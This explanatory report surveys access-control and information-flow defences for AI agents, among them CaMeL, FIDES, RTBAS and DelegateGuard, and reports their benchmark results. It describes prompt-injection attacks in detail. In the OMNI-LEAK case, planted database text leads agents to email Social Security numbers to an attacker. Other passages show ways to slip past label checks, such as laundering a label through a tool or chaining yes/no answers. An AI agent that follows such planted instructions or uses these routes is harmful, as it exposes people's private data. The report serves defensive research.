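SEAgent's average hides a large loss on tasks that need two tools. With its memory on, SEAgent got 50.0% of these tasks right, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected agent. It did slightly better than the unprotected agent on tasks that needed one tool or at least three. With the memory off, the gap on two-tool tasks was about eight points. Ji and colleagues call the overall difference modest, but a company whose employees mostly ask for one search and one follow-up would notice the loss on two-tool tasks.

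DelegateGuard completed every ordinary workflow. In a test with scripted agents, a simpler control, a fixed list of permitted destinations, matched it on the main measure by also reducing leaks to 20%, and completed all the tasks. But DelegateGuard blocked all ten actions in which an agent either continued after its task had ended or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination, while the list allowed them all.

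Checks on single calls also miss combinations, such as the two payroll totals that together revealed Anna's salary. In a similar example from *Bounded Agents*, a token permits an agent to read documents and send email but can't forbid it from emailing what it has read. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and listed limiting such accumulated access as one of the main unsolved problems.

Another gap is that Progent and ScopeGate check only tool calls, not what the model writes to the user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for this. If Ruth's assistant legitimately reads the salary file and then includes a salary in an answer that Tom can see, neither system checks that answer.

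The leaks that remained in DelegateGuard's test with Qwen came from one kind of task. An agent had to review code with a security flaw that was still secret, and post its comments where outsiders could read them. Posting there was part of the job, so the grant permitted it, and the agent included the secret in its comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no check like this one, which ignores the text of the comment, can prevent such a leak. The agent, purpose, kind of data and destination are the same for a harmless comment and for one that contains the secret, so the check has to allow both or refuse both.

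## Can a system control where information goes after the agent has read it?

DelegateGuard failed to keep a secret security flaw out of a public code review comment. To stop that leak, software would need to track what information was used to write the comment as well as where the comment was going.

Permission to read information is separate from permission to share it, and an agent can confuse the two even if it never writes to a stranger. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. Permission to read the records doesn't allow the assistant to send them to an outside service for processing or to ask another agent to review the draft, because each step is a separate disclosure.

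In information-flow control, software labels each piece of data with who may receive it, copies the label to anything made from that data, and checks the label before anything goes out. It is a modern attempt at what Saltzer and Schroeder called "putting strings on information."

### Two documents and four readers

The mathematics goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. A lattice, in this use, is a set of labels in which any two have a combined label that is at least as strict as both and no stricter than it has to be. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply the idea to agents. In one version, a label is simply the set of people who may read an item, and the combined label is the intersection:

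readers(*x* and *y* together) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a sales plan, while Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a customer's complaint. An agent summarises both documents, and the summary gets the label

{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}

The software releases the summary only if everyone who will see it is in that set:

audience ⊆ readers

The rule allows a message to Ben and Chloe but blocks a post in a channel with all four people, because Ana could learn about the complaint and Dev could learn about the sales plan. The rule doesn't depend on the summary's content, so it would keep the summary from Ana even if the model had used only the sales plan.

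An agent in a shared channel needs the same test, but here the label also stays with the data after the agent has read it. Rewording the text doesn't remove the label, because software stores the label separately. In principle, the rule could keep Tom from learning the head of marketing's salary even when the agent runs on a service account that can read it. The salary's label would list Ruth and a few others but not Tom, so the software would withhold a reply to him.

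Labels can also record who might have written something. When an agent summarizes two documents, the summary's label is the union of their labels, because anyone who could have changed either document could have influenced the summary. Most systems use a simpler version with two values, trusted and untrusted, and treat a mixture as untrusted.

Costa and colleagues base one rule on each kind of label. The first allows information to go only to its permitted readers, and the second allows an action with consequences only if no untrusted text influenced it. The first rule alone would stop a stranger's email from getting the agent to send the stranger the payroll, but not from getting it to delete a file. Under the second rule alone, the agent could send any information to anyone as long as only trusted text had led to it, so the company would be assuming that its users mean every disclosure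 they ask for.

### A leak past a working permission check

An experiment with cooperating agents shows why a check on reading may not be enough. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an orchestrator agent divides the user's request between a database agent, which handles questions about employees, and an email agent, which handles messages. One database table is public, and a private one holds Social Security numbers. If the user has no right to the private table, the database agent can't read it or find out that it exists, so the excess access is zero.

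The attacker has no right to the private table either, but can get text into the public one. Later, a privileged employee asks something harmless, such as which department Mark works in. The database agent reads the planted text, fetches the Social Security numbers using the employee's permissions, and tells the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker. The orchestrator passes the instruction to the email agent, which sends the numbers. The database was right to release them, since the employee was entitled to them.

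Naik and colleagues ran the test 3,000 times on each of five models. The table gives the average number of employee questions per successful theft and the range across three database sizes.

| Model | Attacker knows the database's structure | Attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 in the smallest, no thefts in the others | No thefts |
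| Claude Sonnet 4 | No thefts | No thefts |

Claude Sonnet 4 often recognised the planted text as suspicious, but its perfect score depended on the setup. In a version without the email agent, the text asked for the private data to be copied into the public table, and Claude Sonnet 4 did this about once in every 78 to 500 questions. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini filled the other roles, a theft succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 questions. The database agent had paraphrased the attacker's instructions, so the orchestrator received what looked like an ordinary request from another agent.

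Naik and colleagues calculate that if one in 500 questions leads to a theft, a company of 100 people could lose the data within five days. If each person asks one question a day and every question brings up the planted text, the chance of at least one theft in those five days is about 63%.

Most questions in a real company wouldn't touch the planted record, so the attack would usually take longer. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better. Adding agents had no consistent effect on the success rate, so the experiment doesn't show that cooperating agents are easier to fool than a single agent.

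Naik and colleagues recommend monitoring every message between agents, but they didn't test information-flow control. In principle, it would stop this theft at the last step. The label on the numbers would list only personnel staff, so the software would refuse to send the email to the attacker's address. The paraphrase that fooled the orchestrator wouldn't matter, as long as the software carried the label from one agent to the next.

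### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

Labels are awkward to use with a language model because anything in its context can affect what it writes. To be safe, software has to give each output the combined label of the whole conversation. After the agent has read one email from outside the company, every later tool call counts as untrusted, and the rule on consequential actions blocks most of what the user wants done.

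CaMeL, the design that Supabase suggested to some of its customers, avoids this by splitting the work between two models. It comes from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues. Suppose Ruth asks the agent to summarize today's emails from suppliers and send the summary to Ben.

1. The first model, the planner, receives Ruth's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, summarises them and sends the result to Ben.
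2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the emails and keeps track of where they came from and who may read them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. The interpreter gives the summary the emails' labels.
4. Before it sends anything, the interpreter compares the labels with the company's rules. If Ben may not read one of the emails, the summary isn't sent.

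If a supplier's email contains an instruction to forward the payroll file, the second model may try to follow it but has no tool for fetching or forwarding anything. The planner never receives the instruction. Surapani and colleagues say that untrusted content can't alter the system's execution, even if it misleads a model. The content can still spoil the summary, for instance by getting the second model to leave it empty.

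Some tasks are harder to plan without looking at the data. Suppose Ruth asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to her calendar. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, handles such tasks by showing the planner as little of the data as possible. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.

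The planner then has a second, isolated model read the emails and answer whether they contain a meeting request. The software restricts the answer to yes or no, and the planner looks only at that answer. If it is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and the names into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading. A stranger's email has influenced the plan, but only through a yes or no, which is too little to contain an instruction. A company can write a rule that allows this small influence but rejects free text.

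*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves the data in the conversation and, before each step, tries to identify the passages that step needs. Another language model can select them, or a small trained network can estimate which ones matter from attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output. The software combines the labels of the selected passages and hides from the agent everything that has a stricter label. If the agent then proposes a call that the combined label doesn't permit, the user has to confirm it.

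The selection can be wrong without causing a leak. If the software wrongly marks a confidential passage as irrelevant, it hides the passage, so the agent can't repeat it but may fail at the task. If the software selects too much, the user gets unnecessary requests for confirmation. The network classified 81% of its test examples correctly, so both kinds of error will occur.

FIDES and RTBAS mainly protect users from outsiders, and neither, as described, would stop Tom. Costa and colleagues assume that the user is trustworthy, and FIDES checks tool calls but not the reply to the user. They note that a company could move the check to cover replies too. RTBAS prompts the user to confirm a risky disclosure, which makes sense only when the data belongs to the user.

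### Results on AgentDojo

Both teams used AgentDojo, whose simulated tasks cover office work, travel, banking and Slack. Without checks, an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o carried out 152 of the planted attacks. FIDES with its checks turned off allowed 21, because the planner could open the variables and read the attacker's text. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent.

These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues reclassified by hand. AgentDojo originally counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its checks on, and 20 against the ordinary agent with the same checks. In some of these cases the software had blocked the call, and in others the rules permitted the action.

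The labels also made a perfect score easier to achieve. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every type of field that at least one AgentDojo attack uses. That is a reasonable way to test whether the enforcement works, but a company doesn't know in advance where attackers will write.

The checks had a large effect on ordinary work. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

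| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On average, FIDES completed about 50% of the tasks, eight percentage points more than the ordinary agent with the same checks but 34 points fewer than that agent without them. Costa and colleagues call the loss modest, which understates it for GPT-4o. FIDES did better with o1, a stronger reasoning model, and its completion rate for travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. The paper also reports that FIDES was 6.3% behind the ordinary agent with o1, but that comparison had the checks turned off, so it leaves out much of the drop in task completion caused by security.

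Many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as making a payment. The software can't distinguish a legitimate payment instruction in a file from one an attacker put there, and a better model wouldn't change that.

RTBAS also blocked every attack that broke its rules. Without attacks, its completion rate was 10% below the unprotected agent's when a language model selected the passages, and 7.4% below with the trained network. On Slack tasks, the completion rate dropped to 22% and 33%, respectively, since many of these tasks require the agent to act on what it finds on a website. The test had no user, so the software skipped every call that needed confirmation. RTBAS would probably complete more tasks with a real user. Each banking task also took about twice as long and cost about twice as much as with the unprotected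 agent. The two teams chose their own labels and rules, so their figures don't establish which system is better.

These evaluations are from 2025, and the models have since been replaced. Newer models would probably complete more tasks, but the security results should carry over because they come from ordinary software. A 2026 test of DelegateGuard, which also checks labels, supports this, though it used the team's own tasks rather than AgentDojo. Tran-Truong and colleagues found that one open model proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and another in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked it every time. In the sources that Surapani and colleagues reviewed, the strongest evidence for information-flow control in agents came from prototypes, not documented production use.

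### Restrictions that accumulate

An intersection can't be larger than the sets that go into it, so a document's readership can only shrink as the agent adds sources. Suppose a department has 40 people and each file is open to 30 of them, chosen independently. The expected number who may read a report based on *k* files is

40 × 0.75ᵏ

which is about nine people for five files and two for ten. Real reader lists overlap more than this, so the number would usually fall more slowly. But a single file restricted to two people is enough to restrict the whole report to those two.

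Computer scientists call this label creep. It gets worse in a long conversation, where a file read for one task can restrict later ones. FIDES and RTBAS reduce it by keeping irrelevant data away from the planner, but they can't help when a report needs data from ten files.

Some restrictions eventually have to be lifted. A company may be willing to publish a department's average salary, but the average is calculated from individual salaries, so its label still lists only the payroll staff. Deliberately removing a restriction is called declassification, and somebody has to decide when it is safe.

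RTBAS gives that decision to the user. Zhong and colleagues tested it on 37 tasks involving shopping, payments and flights, in which the agent held private details such as card numbers. Asking for confirmation every time was unnecessary in 11 tasks, while RTBAS with a language model as the judge asked unnecessarily in three. In four others, it should have asked but instead hid the private data and continued without it, which is safe but can prevent the agent from booking a flight.

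For her own card number, the user is the right person to ask. For the average salary, the right person is somebody in payroll, who won't want to answer such requests all day. A company could let a model decide instead, but disclosure would then depend on a model's judgement again, which Costa and colleagues warn can dilute the guarantee. Tran-Truong and colleagues conclude that a channel visible to outsiders needs release rules and content monitoring in addition to permission checks.

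### Missing and wrong labels

All of these systems rely on the data being labelled correctly. In the AgentDojo office tasks, RTBAS missed a possible planted instruction because it was in text written by the user, which was labelled as trusted. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees depend on the quality of the labels and the rules.

Some labels can come from existing records. FIDES treats an email's sender and recipients as its readers, although someone may have shared it more widely since. Ordinary files are harder because few companies label them, as Varonis found. DelegateGuard doesn't let unlabelled data leave the company, which is the safe choice, but at a company with few labels this would also stop most work involving customers.

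A tool can also lose a label. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent with one tool that sends messages and another that reads sent messages. If the second tool labels everything it returns as public, the agent can send a secret to its own user, read it back, and then pass it to anyone. This requires no outsider, and each tool looks reasonable by itself. Surapani and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to keep labels attached when a model summarises a text, software turns it into numbers for searching by meaning, or an agent stores it in memory.

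### Secrets built from permitted answers

Even correct labels follow only data that moves directly. Suppose an agent reads the list of planned redundancies and then books a meeting between Anna and the personnel department. The calendar entry contains no text from the list, but a colleague who sees it can guess that Anna is on it. Costa and colleagues state that FIDES doesn't prevent this kind of inference. A system that prevented it would have to block almost every visible action after the agent read something secret.

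Small releases can also add up. A yes-or-no answer reveals very little, so a company might let such answers through. But if Tom knows that a salary is a whole number of thousands between 0 and 127,000, there are 128 (2⁷) possibilities, so seven well-chosen questions are enough to find it. He would start by asking whether it is more than 63,000.

Reader sets give the wrong answer for the two payroll totals that revealed Anna's salary. Tom may read both the May and June totals, so he is in the intersection of their reader sets. The software therefore labels the difference between the totals, which is Anna's salary, as readable by him. Combining labels works when a result is no more sensitive than its sources, but Anna's salary is more sensitive than either total.

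In a September 2026 review, Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements for authorizing agents. The least satisfied requirement, they say, was limiting what an agent may piece together to what its task needs. Information-flow control and records of where data came from partially met it, and the other eight families didn't address it. Two of the reviewers assigned the ratings, which cover only the sources they reviewed, so a system they didn't find might do better. They found no system that limits the total information an agent uses to what the original task requires, and they conclude that people discover leaks of pieced-together information only by examining the logs afterwards.

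For now, a company can only write rules for the combinations it already knows about. For example, it can release payroll totals only once a year, or only when at least three people have joined or left.
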